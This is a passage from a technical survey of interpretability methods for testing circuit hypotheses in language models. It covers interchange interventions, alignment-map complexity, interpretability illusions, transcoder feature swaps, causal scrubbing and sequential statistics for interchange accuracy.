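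It is also unclear whether the heads transmit the repeated name or its position, first or second, in the opening pair. Suppose the base names John first and Mary second, the source begins "When Mary and John went to the store", and John is the giver in both. If the heads transmit the name, the answer stays "Mary", because John is still the repeated name. If they transmit the position, they mark the base's second name, Mary, and the answer becomes "John". The prompts include both orders, but the published scores don't separate these cases. The distinction matters particularly for GPT-2 small, because Franco and colleagues found that its circuits for this task form two clusters, one for each order.

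### A number that changes twice

Zhang and Lu (2026) found in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* that models that accept both images and text can often report a fact about a picture but fail to use it. Qwen3.5-9B counted the objects in the initial scene correctly in 100 of 160 cases. In 50 of those 100, it gave the wrong total after two imagined changes, such as adding two cabinets and then three more. When the prompt stated the initial count, the model got all 50 right.

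A natural hypothesis is that the model solves such problems by working out the state after the first change and using it to calculate the state after the second. Zhang and Lu tested this on text-only problems about a number in a register. The model usually solves these problems. Below, "donor" means the source in an interchange intervention, and "recipient" means the base.

| Run | Start | After action 1 | After action 2 |
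|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 10 | Set to 2: 2 | Add 3: 5 |
| Donor | 10 | Add 2: 12 | Remove 1: 11 |
| Recipient with the donor's intermediate state | 10 | 12 | Add 3: 15 |

The prediction is the recipient's second action applied to the donor's intermediate state:

predicted answer = 12 + 3 = 15

An answer of 15 would be good evidence that the swap transferred the state and that the model then used it. Copying alone can't produce 15, because it appears in neither prompt and is the answer to neither problem. The donor's own answer, 11, would suggest that the swap had copied a finished result. An answer of 12 would suggest that the model had received the number but skipped the remaining action.

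The experimenters used 16 pairs of problems. In each trial, they replaced the output of one block, or layer, at one token. They tried eight blocks and three token positions: the end of the first action, the end of the second, and the end of the question. The model never gave the predicted answer in the 384 trials (16 × 8 × 3).

The swaps still had some effect. Thirteen answers changed, and the log-probability of the original problem's correct answer fell by 0.053 on average, with a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero. An experimenter testing only whether the tokens influence the output could have reported a positive result. But the log-probability of the predicted answer rose by 0.004, with an interval that includes zero. The model gave the original correct answer in 87.5 per cent of trials, the same share as when the experimenters inserted a prompt's own values.

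In one control, which used random donors, the model kept its original answer in 111 of 112 trials. Its output still matched the prediction in 16 trials, which makes the control look more successful than the main experiment, but in at least 15 of those trials the predicted answer was the model's original one. Such matches were impossible in the main experiment, because every pair had a predicted answer different from the model's usual one.

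### How much the failure rules out

The 384 trials are repeated interventions on only 16 pairs, as Zhang and Lu point out. The 48 trials at block 31 also had no chance of success, because this block appears to be the model's last and no later layer can use a change made there at an earlier token. In a related experiment with images, replacing the block's output did not change the log-probabilities at all. These 48 trials therefore provide no evidence about the intermediate state.

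The other trials are evidence against the alignment in which one token at one layer carries the state, and Zhang and Lu limit their conclusion to that alignment. The model might spread the state over several tokens, so that the unswapped tokens still supply the recipient's value. It might also skip the intermediate state. In the example, the recipient's prompt contains "set the register value to exactly 2" and the instruction to add 3, so the model could read the two numbers at the end and add them directly.

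In a related experiment, Zhang and Lu took activations from a run in which the prompt stated the initial count and inserted them into a run where the model had to find the count in the image. As a control, they used a sham donor that contained the same number labelled as an unrelated entry. They tested 32 combinations of block and position. The best raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.040 more than the sham did, with an interval above zero. On a separate set of scenes, the interval included zero, and none of the 17 wrong answers became correct. An apparent effect in one of 32 combinations is not surprising.

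### An effect and the predicted effect

A simple calculation shows why a changed answer is such weak evidence. Suppose that, if a hypothesis is true, a swap produces the predicted answer 90 per cent of the time. If it is false, suppose the swap merely disrupts the model, which then picks at random among n plausible answers. The predicted answer is then

0.9 ÷ (1/n) = 0.9n

times as likely if the hypothesis is true. For two names the ratio is only 1.8, but for 50 state capitals it is 45. Now suppose the experimenter records only that the answer changed. With 50 capitals, random choice changes the answer 98 per cent of the time, at least as often as a true hypothesis need do. The change does nothing to favour the hypothesis over disruption.

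This is why "Sacramento" was such good evidence in the Dallas experiment. A successful swap is also more informative when a task has many possible answers. None of the swaps on the register problems succeeded, but each success would have been stronger evidence than a success on the names task.

For a traced circuit, the most useful swaps are at nodes several steps before the output. A supernode that promotes "DAG" should pass almost any swap, much as the name movers do, because it already represents the answer. The "Digital" supernode can fail in more ways, because later parts of the model must combine the new initial with the other two after the swap.

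### Heads, tokens and transcoder features

The two studies swapped attention heads and whole token vectors, and neither result transfers directly to the features in an attribution graph. Heads and token vectors are parts of the original model, so swapping them requires no layer range and leaves no reconstruction error. Swapping transcoder features leaves the reconstruction errors at their values from the base prompt, which can make the swap fail at natural strength, as in the Dallas calculation.

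Heads and token vectors have the opposite problem of carrying too much. One head may send several signals, and swapping its output moves them all. By the end of the second action, the donor's token vector may contain "remove 1" along with the number 12. Inserting the whole vector could then give 11 even if the model keeps an intermediate state. Swapping only a group of features for the register's value could in principle move the 12 alone. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to examine GPT-2 small on the names task and compares its findings with the published circuit. Such a comparison could help identify features that separate the signals within a head.

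The largest difference for the names task is attention. Subject-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend. As with the multiple-choice question, an intervention with attention frozen would therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if the experimenter had found the right features for the repeated name.

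## When an alignment map can fit any algorithm

The swaps in the names task and the register problems replaced attention heads and whole token vectors, so the experimenters had little freedom in choosing what to copy. Many interchange tests allow much more. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains a rotation of a layer's activations until swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the high-level model predicts. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. With such a map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100 per cent whichever algorithm the experimenter proposed.

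### A map that contains the answers

The theorem allows any invertible function φ from a layer's activations to an equal number of new coordinates. To perform a swap, the experimenter applies φ to the activations h of both runs, copies the coordinates aligned with a high-level variable from the source to the base, and applies the inverse:

h_new = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source) )

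The network then continues from h_new. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead the rest of the network to give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
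- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a randomly initialised transformer. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

The addition problems illustrate the proof. Suppose a network solves all 10,000 of them, and the variable to swap is the ones digit of the first number. On ordinary problems, let φ encode the entire problem in every coordinate, for example as 3659 for 36 + 59. Anyone who knows the code can then read any variable in any algorithm from any coordinate.

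Suppose we copy the ones-digit coordinate from 30 + 59 into the run on 36 + 59. The result has 3059 in one coordinate and 3659 in the others. No ordinary problem produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to it. We can choose activations that make the network output 99, which confirms the algorithm that joins a separate tens digit and ones digit, or activations that make it output 89, which confirms the algorithm that picks the suitable number nearest to an estimate. Either map gives an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network.

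We must give every mixture different activations to keep φ invertible. This is always possible because uncountably many activations lead to each answer, while the inputs and swaps need only countably many. φ does the arithmetic, and the network only converts the activations we chose into an answer.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new examples. The simplest map selects individual neurons, as in the earliest interchange interventions. The linear map rotates the activations, as DAS does. The most flexible map is a reversible residual network, a neural network with an exact inverse.

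On the hierarchical equality task, with linear maps, the variables for the two equalities seemed easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The non-linear map also exceeded 80 per cent IIA on untrained networks with random weights, while guessing would give about 50 per cent because the answer is either True or False.

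A second task asks for the value of a logical formula that one can write in two ways, where A, B and C each stand for whether two vectors are equal:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

With linear maps, the shorter formula scored higher, particularly in later layers, where the IIA of the longer one approached 50 per cent. With ten-layer non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly, so only the linear maps gave any evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

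The experiments on language models used the names task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person in the opening pair. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models. These models can't solve the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, but their activations still contain enough information about the prompt for the map to compute the answer. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only on the fully trained model.

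Some maps were too hard to learn. A third algorithm for the equality task first copies one of the four input vectors, and its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy but never exceeded 55 per cent on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity rather than to anything that rules out the algorithm.

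### Complexity against accuracy

The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding how complex an alignment map may be. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a model encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, a perfect score no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another, or even a trained model from a random one. Between these extremes, a more complex map usually scores higher, and no principle determines how much complexity is too much.

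Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property on its own, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the property. A flexible alignment map reintroduces this problem for interventions, which seemed to solve it by testing whether the model uses the information.

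The most common response is to restrict maps to rotations. This rules out the construction in the proof, because a rotation determines the activations for every mixture, so the map can't assign answers one by one. But it doesn't entirely prevent a map from learning the task, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with linear maps was higher than the network's accuracy.

Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and the linear map scored reasonably high. This is good evidence that the trained model contains something about the order of names that the random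 model lacks.

Testing an alignment map on new inputs of a familiar kind is a weaker safeguard. In *Parasite Features*, fairly simple maps could give Llama's supposed carry any value from 1 to 9, even on new pairs of problems.

Researchers could also justify linear maps with evidence that models encode information linearly, but that evidence is mixed. Some studies found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These findings count against assigning each concept a single direction, but they don't necessarily rule out linear maps, because a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle. The justification could also become circular if researchers rely on interchange tests with linear maps to learn how models encode information. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and acknowledge that they can't formalise their intuition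 in favour of linear encoding.

### Transcoder features as a restriction

An attribution graph comes with its own restriction, because transcoder training fixes the features before anyone proposes an algorithm. A learned direction in a layer with 1,000 dimensions has 999 numbers that DAS can adjust to make the swaps succeed. Choosing one feature from a transcoder with 10 million involves much less freedom, equivalent to about 23 yes-or-no decisions. The effect of a swap on the activations is also fixed:

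h_new = h_base + Σ (a_i on the source − a_i on the base) · d_i

where a_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is the vector it writes. An experimenter can't assign a convenient set of activations to each mixture of features, so the construction in the theorem fails.

However, features do not form an alignment map in the theorem's sense. A transcoder has far more features than the layer has dimensions, and it leaves a reconstruction error, so one can't convert activations into features and back without loss. After a swap, the feature values the transcoder computes from the new activations may differ from those the experimenter inserted. Using features also assumes that the model adds up separate vectors for separate concepts. If the model stores a variable in some other form, a swap of features may fail even though the model uses the variable.

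Hand-made supernodes restore much of the freedom. The default graph for the acronym prompt has 55 nodes, so if any subset could form a supernode, 2⁵⁵ groupings would be possible, or about 36 quadrillion. Suppose a wrong grouping passes each of 20 swaps by chance, independently and with probability ½, as it might in a task with two possible names. About 34 billion groupings would pass all 20. With 50 equally likely answers, as for state capitals, the expected number would be practically zero.

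Researchers usually group features that respond to the same concept, and nobody searches through every grouping. But researchers who revise a supernode after seeing which swaps failed risk fitting the grouping to the results. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this in the Dallas example by fixing the groupings beforehand. Birardi and Paulo grouped features by rule, which leaves even less freedom to choose a grouping.

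### A pathway that is normally unused

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap along a single direction can change the output as predicted by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. This direction combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later parts of the model, with a dormant one, which could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Swapping along the combined direction transfers some of the difference between the prompts from the disconnected part to the dormant part.

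Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. The direction h₁ + h₂ has the value 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and copying the source value into the base adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂.

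| What the swap copies | h₁, h₂, h₃ after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The direction h₁ − h₂ | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

Copying h₁ + h₂ makes the output equal to the source's input for every pair, so this direction has an IIA of 100 per cent even though neither unit affects the output on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common inside MLP layers, where many directions in the hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. They used DAS to find a direction in GPT-2 small that seems to encode the order of the names, but it lies in an MLP layer with a negligible role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They report a similar result for factual recall. They also found a direction in the residual stream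 that does appear to represent name order, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the disconnected part of a direction and swapping only what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they consider the direction suspect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. In the example, removing the disconnected part of the correct direction, h₃, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. The misleading direction, h₁ + h₂, keeps two fifths of the effect, so the check rates it above the correct one.

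Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining direction to length 1, and claim that this makes the problem worse. In this example, rescaling restores the full effect, because the swap then gives hidden values of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 5. But rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the rescaled check can't distinguish them either.

Their other objection is to the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in MLP layers had an IIA of 0.0 to 4.2 per cent, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the original prompts right. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the swap reduced the gap between the logits of the two names, which can shrink considerably without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues regard 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions facts about the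 geometry of a network's representations.

The objection weakens the evidence that this happens at high IIA in real models, but the small network still shows that it can happen. Whether to call it an illusion depends on what is claimed about the direction h₁ + h₂. Intervening on it reliably controls the output, but it is a wrong account of how the network produces its output without intervention.

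### A part with more effect than the whole

A simpler check is to compare the effect of copying one direction with the effect of copying the whole state that contains it. In the last row of the table, copying all of h₁ and h₂ has no effect, while copying one direction within them has the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) develops this comparison into a general method and proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4 and h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, so the total effect is zero.

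DAS often produces such an excess because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction in the state just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Swapping it moved the balance between "great" and "terrible" 3.0 times as far as copying the entire state. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effect fell close to that target across fourteen models.

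Inside the networks, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the places tested, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. This supports the concern that a learned direction can appear important where the network's state ordinarily makes no difference. However, most of the excess came through attention rather than the MLP route that Makelov and colleagues describe. IIA can hide such an excess because it measures only whether the predicted answer wins, not by how much.

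### More than one valid explanation

The small copying network also has more than one valid alignment. In terms of the directions h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, it computes

y = x − x + x

and Wu and colleagues point out that such a computation copies the input in two different ways. An experimenter can align the variable x with h₃ or with h₁ + h₂ and get a perfect score for both.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, that is, whether the evidence can single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues summarise the result: several algorithms can align with the same network, and one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. A successful test therefore doesn't show that a rival algorithm would have failed, or that the variable is found only in the subspace the experimenter chose. Attribution graphs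 have a similar problem, since two kinds of transcoder gave different paths for the same prompt about Copenhagen.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case in which two variables are always equal but only one causes the output, and an abstraction identifies the wrong one as the cause. For example, a simple network might compute y = x₁ and ignore x₂, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as its only permitted inputs. The explanation that the output copies x₂ predicts the correct output for both. Changing x₂ alone would refute it, but this would create an input such as (0, 1), which the analysis excludes. The post argues that explanations of this kind satisfy definitions such as that of Geiger and colleagues.

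One reply in the discussion is that every causal explanation depends on assumptions about its inputs, so this one should state the condition x₁ = x₂. The post's author agrees that the predictions would then be correct, but says the explanation would still not be a good account of the mechanism. The disagreement matters for language models because prompts built from a template often contain properties that always change together, as the state and its capital did in the Dallas swaps.

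### What a high score supports

According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100 per cent means the high-level model faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. A high score therefore justifies predictions about further swaps of the same kind, with the same map and similar inputs. It supports the stronger claim, that the network computes the variable in ordinary runs, only if the map had little freedom to produce the result and the swapped part has no more effect than the whole state around it. Even then, another algorithm might have done as well.

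An attribution graph can provide evidence on this point because it records which quantities are active and connected in an ordinary run. A graph of the copying network, with its hidden units as nodes, would have a path from x through h₃ to y. It would have no edge from h₁ to the output and no node for h₂, which is always zero, so it would not support the direction h₁ + h₂. In the network with two equal inputs, the graph would have an edge of 1 from x₁ and none from x₂. IIA can't show which input the network uses if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every permitted input.

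In a language model, however, the graph's edges come from a transcoder. When two quantities are always equal, as in the network with x, u and y, the transcoder may read the wrong one, and the graph then attributes the effect to the wrong variable.

Transcoders are probably less vulnerable to dormant pathways. Their features write to the output of an MLP, so the features can't include disconnected directions inside the MLP, although the residual stream may also have disconnected directions. Reconstruction training also penalises a feature that turns a disconnected signal into a dormant one, because on ordinary text the feature would write something that the MLP doesn't. The penalty doesn't rule out such features, since even large transcoders leave considerable reconstruction error.

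## An interchange test for a traced circuit, step by step

Transcoder features leave less room than a trained alignment map for fitting an explanation to the results, but only if the experimenter fixes the feature groups, layer, strength and prompts before running any swaps. In the published swaps on the state-and-capital circuit, some of these choices were not fixed in advance. The Anthropic researchers adjusted the strength and layer range for each case, and Birardi and Paulo counted the best of several feature combinations for each pair. Existing tools allow a stricter test of the same circuit. The prompts, counts and predicted answers below are an example design for that test, not reported results.

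### Variables, values and prompts

The two-step account has one intermediate variable, the state. A second question gives the account more ways to fail. Suppose half the prompts ask for the capital of the state containing a city, and the other half ask for that state's postal abbreviation. The high-level model is then

state = the state that contains the city

question = capital or abbreviation

answer = what the question asks for about that state

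The state has 50 possible values and the question has two, so the experimenter can write out all 100 answers before tracing anything.

With three cities per state, there are 300 prompts. State capitals are poor choices, because a prompt about Austin already contains the answer. Names like Kansas City are also poor choices, because there is a Kansas City in both Missouri and Kansas. The experimenter should also drop any prompt that the model answers incorrectly without intervention, since no swap can be expected to produce a capital that the model can't produce on its own. Dropping prompts narrows the claim, so the result should include the number dropped.

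### Fixing the feature groups

The experimenter traces graphs for both questions about one city in each state and keeps the state's other two cities for the test. Holding out whole states would not work, because features for California appear only on prompts that involve California. But the experimenter can tune the grouping rule on ten states and then exclude them from the test, which leaves 40. Birardi and Paulo similarly refined their rule on a few pilot circuits before freezing it, but they had only one city per state, so they could not test the features on new cities.

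Grouping features by rule seems to work almost as well as grouping them by hand. Birardi and Paulo used either their own rule-based groups for Texas or those from a published, hand-labelled graph to try to change the answer to Austin on prompts about the other 49 states. The rule-based groups succeeded for 40 states, the hand-labelled ones for 38, and random features for none. The difference between 40 and 38 is well within chance.

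The state variable must correspond to the same features in every swap, so the experimenter aligns it with the feature groups for all the states together. Copying this whole set from a run on the Oakland prompt gives the California features their values from that run and sets the Texas features to theirs, normally zero. The experimenter likewise aligns the question variable with both the features for saying a capital and those for saying an abbreviation.

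### Making the swap

To avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice, the experimenter can choose a single layer L and change the residual stream once, just after it:

x_new = x_base + Σ (a_i on the source − a_i on the base) · D_i

The sum covers every feature i in the aligned set. D_i is the total of the vectors that feature i writes up to layer L. The formula has no multiplier, so the features keep their natural strength. All later layers recompute, including their attention patterns and normalisation.

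The choice of L matters because features computed before layer L keep their base values. If "say Austin" is already active by layer L, it will counteract a swap to California. The experimenter can compare layers on the cities used for tracing, but must then use the same layer for every test pair.

Free attention also affects which positions to change. If Texas features are active on both "Dallas" and the last word of the prompt, and the experimenter changes only the last word, an attention head in a later layer can copy the Texas information back from "Dallas". The swap should therefore include every position where the state features are active. City names may have different numbers of tokens, so it is safer to match positions by role, such as the last token of the city's name, than by counting from the start.

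### Reconstruction errors

The formula leaves the reconstruction errors at their base values, which may still raise the probability of Austin. The experimenter could also copy the errors from the source, but that would test the errors along with the features.

Suppose labelled state features carry 40 per cent of the model's information about the state, reconstruction errors carry 20 per cent, and other features carry the rest. If these contributions add linearly, swapping the labelled features leaves Austin ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. Swapping the errors too puts Sacramento ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone who reported only the combined swap would credit the labelled features with information that the transcoder failed to represent.

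The main score should therefore come from swapping the features alone, with the errors left at their base values. Two more swaps, one of features and errors together and one of errors alone, would help explain a failure. If only the combined swap works, the hypothesis about the state may be right even though the graph is missing part of the mechanism. But the errors can contain information about the city or the question, so a swap that includes them moves more than the state.

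### Features that overlap

Even without reconstruction errors, swapping features is not quite the operation the theory describes. A distributed interchange uses an invertible translation into new coordinates (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025), so translating the activations again after the swap gives back exactly the values the experimenter inserted.

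That guarantee does not hold for a dictionary with more features than dimensions. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and, for simplicity, each feature reads and writes along the same direction. The Dallas feature's direction is (1, 0), the California feature's is (0.6, 0.8), and both have a threshold of 4.5. On the base prompt the stream is (5, 0), so the Dallas feature has value 5 and the California feature is inactive. On the source prompt the stream is (3, 4), so the California feature has value 5 and the Dallas feature is inactive.

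The experimenter now adds the California feature's 5 to the base and leaves Dallas at 5. The stream becomes (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4). Later layers receive this stream, and reading the features from it with the dictionary gives 8 for each instead of the intended 5, because their directions overlap.

A simple precaution is to read the features again after each swap and report how far they are from the intended values. The experimenter could also swap everything in the space spanned by the group's vectors:

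x_new = x_base + P · (x_source − x_base)

where P projects onto that space. This is a proper distributed interchange, and nobody has trained P to make the swaps succeed. But it also moves any errors and unlabelled features that lie in the same space. With groups for 50 states, the space may be so large that the operation comes close to swapping the whole stream.

### One donor, then two

The table gives the predictions for a base prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

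| Variable swapped | Source for the state | Source for the question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Oakland, capital | None | Sacramento |
| State | Oakland, abbreviation | None | Sacramento |
| State | Houston, capital | None | Austin |
| Question | None | Miami, abbreviation | TX |
| Both | Oakland, capital | Miami, abbreviation | CA |

When the Oakland source prompt is about the state's abbreviation, its answer is "CA". If the swapped features represent that answer instead of the state, the model should output "CA" rather than "Sacramento". The Houston swap tests whether the features represent the state or the city.

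Swapping both variables is the most demanding test. The three runs on their own produce "Austin", "Sacramento" and "FL", so copying a finished answer can't produce "CA". The model has to combine a state from one prompt with a question from another. The joint swap can also fail even when each variable passes separately, as happened with the linear graph for the network that computes OR.

The 40 test states, with two new cities and two questions each, give 160 prompts, or 25,600 pairs of base and source if all the prompts pass the screening. Swapping the state variable should change the answer in 24,960 of these pairs. Swapping the question variable should change it in only half, so the experimenter should separately report accuracy on the pairs where the answer should change. The experimenter should also score complete answers, because a tokeniser might give Columbia and Columbus, both state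 capitals, the same first piece.

### Two comparisons

Random features give a baseline. At natural strength, they should be chosen from features active on at least one of the two prompts, and they should change the stream by about as much in total as the labelled group does. Matching them by number and layer, as Birardi and Paulo did, isn't enough at this strength because most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and copying a zero over a zero changes nothing.

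Swapping the whole residual stream at layer L, at the same positions, shows how well swapping the labelled features could have worked. The source and base prompts must contain the same question, because this swap replaces everything at those positions. If the whole-stream swap gives the predicted answer in 95 per cent of pairs and the feature swap does so in 60 per cent, the information is available at that layer, but the labelled features carry only part of it. If the whole-stream swap succeeds in only 20 per cent, the layer or the positions are probably wrong, and the features' failure is weak evidence about their labels.

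A high score for the whole-stream swap is not evidence for the two-step account, because a model that had already computed the answer would also score high. If swapping the features scores higher than swapping the whole stream, the experimenter should suspect that the feature swap uses a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Matched or random donors

A random donor may differ from the base in many ways at once, and the resulting mix of activations may be unlike any the model normally produces. Using donors similar to the base reduces this risk. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, tested how much the choice of donor matters by copying the output of one attention or MLP layer between prompts, at the last token only.

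They measured the gap Y between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, and scored each layer by

S = average of (Y before the swap − Y after it)² / (2 × variance of Y across prompts)

The squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution averages twice the variance. A score of 1 therefore means that the gap after the swap is no closer to its original value than the gap on an unrelated prompt. The researchers treat a higher score as a warning that the swap has pushed the model outside its normal range. This happened on an induction task when they swapped the first MLP layer's output. In one example, the correct word fell from first place to 3,408th.

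For factual questions in GPT-2 small, how closely the donors matched made little difference to the scores. Donors normally came from the ten prompts most similar in their logit gap and in how much each layer contributed directly to the output. As the choice of donor varied from the single closest prompt to a random one, the first MLP layer scored between 0.12 and 0.19, and a late attention layer scored between 0.04 and 0.06.

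The overlap between the donor and base prompts mattered much more. The first MLP layer scored 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation (citizenship versus ownership, for example), but only 0.081 when they shared the relation. The late attention layer's score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when they shared the subject. Guo and colleagues conclude that the MLP layer mainly carries the relation at that position, and that the attention layer mainly carries the subject.

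For the state circuit, this suggests choosing donors by the variables they share with the base rather than by general similarity. Random donors would rarely come from the same state, so an average over them would barely reflect whether Houston and Dallas are interchangeable. A better design sets aside a fixed number of swaps for each combination of same or different state and same or different question. The study by Guo and colleagues measures how far an answer moves, not whether it moves to a predicted value, so matching might still affect interchange accuracy. Running part of the test with both matched and random donors would show whether it does.

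### Resampling what the graph leaves out

An interchange test changes a variable and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead changes everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the answer stays the same. It replaces internal values with those from other prompts, but only in combinations that leave every value in the high-level model unchanged.

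Such a test could check the known shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin", which the two-step account of the state circuit leaves out. Causal scrubbing would treat the city as two copies, one for the path through the state and one for the shortcut. The first copy could come from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas, and the second from a prompt about any city, such as Oakland. If the two-step account is complete, the model should still answer "Austin". If it starts to answer "Sacramento", the shortcut matters.

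The experimenter can do the same with pruned features, reconstruction errors and attention patterns. It helps to take each from a different random prompt, because in an ordinary interchange everything outside the swapped group comes from one base prompt. The omitted parts therefore remain consistent with one another and may together push the output toward the old answer. Using separate prompts removes that consistency. Resampling the omitted parts one at a time as well would show which of them causes a failure.

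A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important always passes causal scrubbing, because it permits no replacements. The usual score also compares averages over a dataset, which can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 on every prompt before resampling, and afterwards 1 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. The average is still 0.8. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt avoids this problem.

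The way an experimenter removes the omitted parts can also change the result, as Miller and colleagues found. In later work by Guo and colleagues, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first of 24 attention and MLP layers for factual questions by their swap score, but ninth when they set each layer's output to zero. Swapping in incorrect content did more than twice as much damage as zeroing. On the names task, the same layer was more sensitive to zeroing than to swapping. A claim that the omitted parts don't matter should therefore hold under at least resampling and replacement by an average value, and the experimenter should report both.

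### How many swaps are enough

Senthil Kumar's score of 0.93 for the repeated name came from runs of 200 pairs each. For such a score on 200 independent pairs, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 · √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) = 0.035

so the interval runs from about 0.895 to 0.965. It would not support a claim that the true accuracy is above 0.90.

The formula also assumes that the experimenter chose the number of pairs in advance. Someone who checks the score every 50 pairs, and ends the test once it looks good enough, has several chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an interval for every sample size. With 95 per cent confidence, the true value lies inside all of these intervals, so the experimenter may check as often as they like and stop at any point.

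The simplest version divides the permitted 5 per cent error among all possible sample sizes. With δ = 0.05, the margin after n pairs is

b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / 2n ), where δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δ_n add up to δ, so the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most 5 per cent. But the margins are wide, at about 0.19 after 200 pairs and 0.07 after 2,000.

A more efficient version is based on betting. To test whether the accuracy could be as low as m, start with a capital of 1 and bet on success at odds that would be fair if the accuracy were exactly m. After each pair, multiply the capital by

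1 + λ · (B − m)

where B is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. For m = 0.90 and λ = 0.5, a success multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. If the accuracy really is 0.90 or lower, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An experimenter whose capital reaches 20 can therefore reject 0.90 and everything below it.

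With 186 successes and 14 failures in 200 pairs, an accuracy of 0.93, the capital is about 2, so an accuracy of 0.90 remains possible. For m = 0.85, the factors are 1.075 for a success and 0.575 for a failure, and the capital is about 300. The data support an accuracy above 0.85 even if the experimenter checked after every pair. A circuit that never failed would need only 62 pairs to rule out 0.90. Asiaee's method adjusts λ as results come in, using only earlier pairs.

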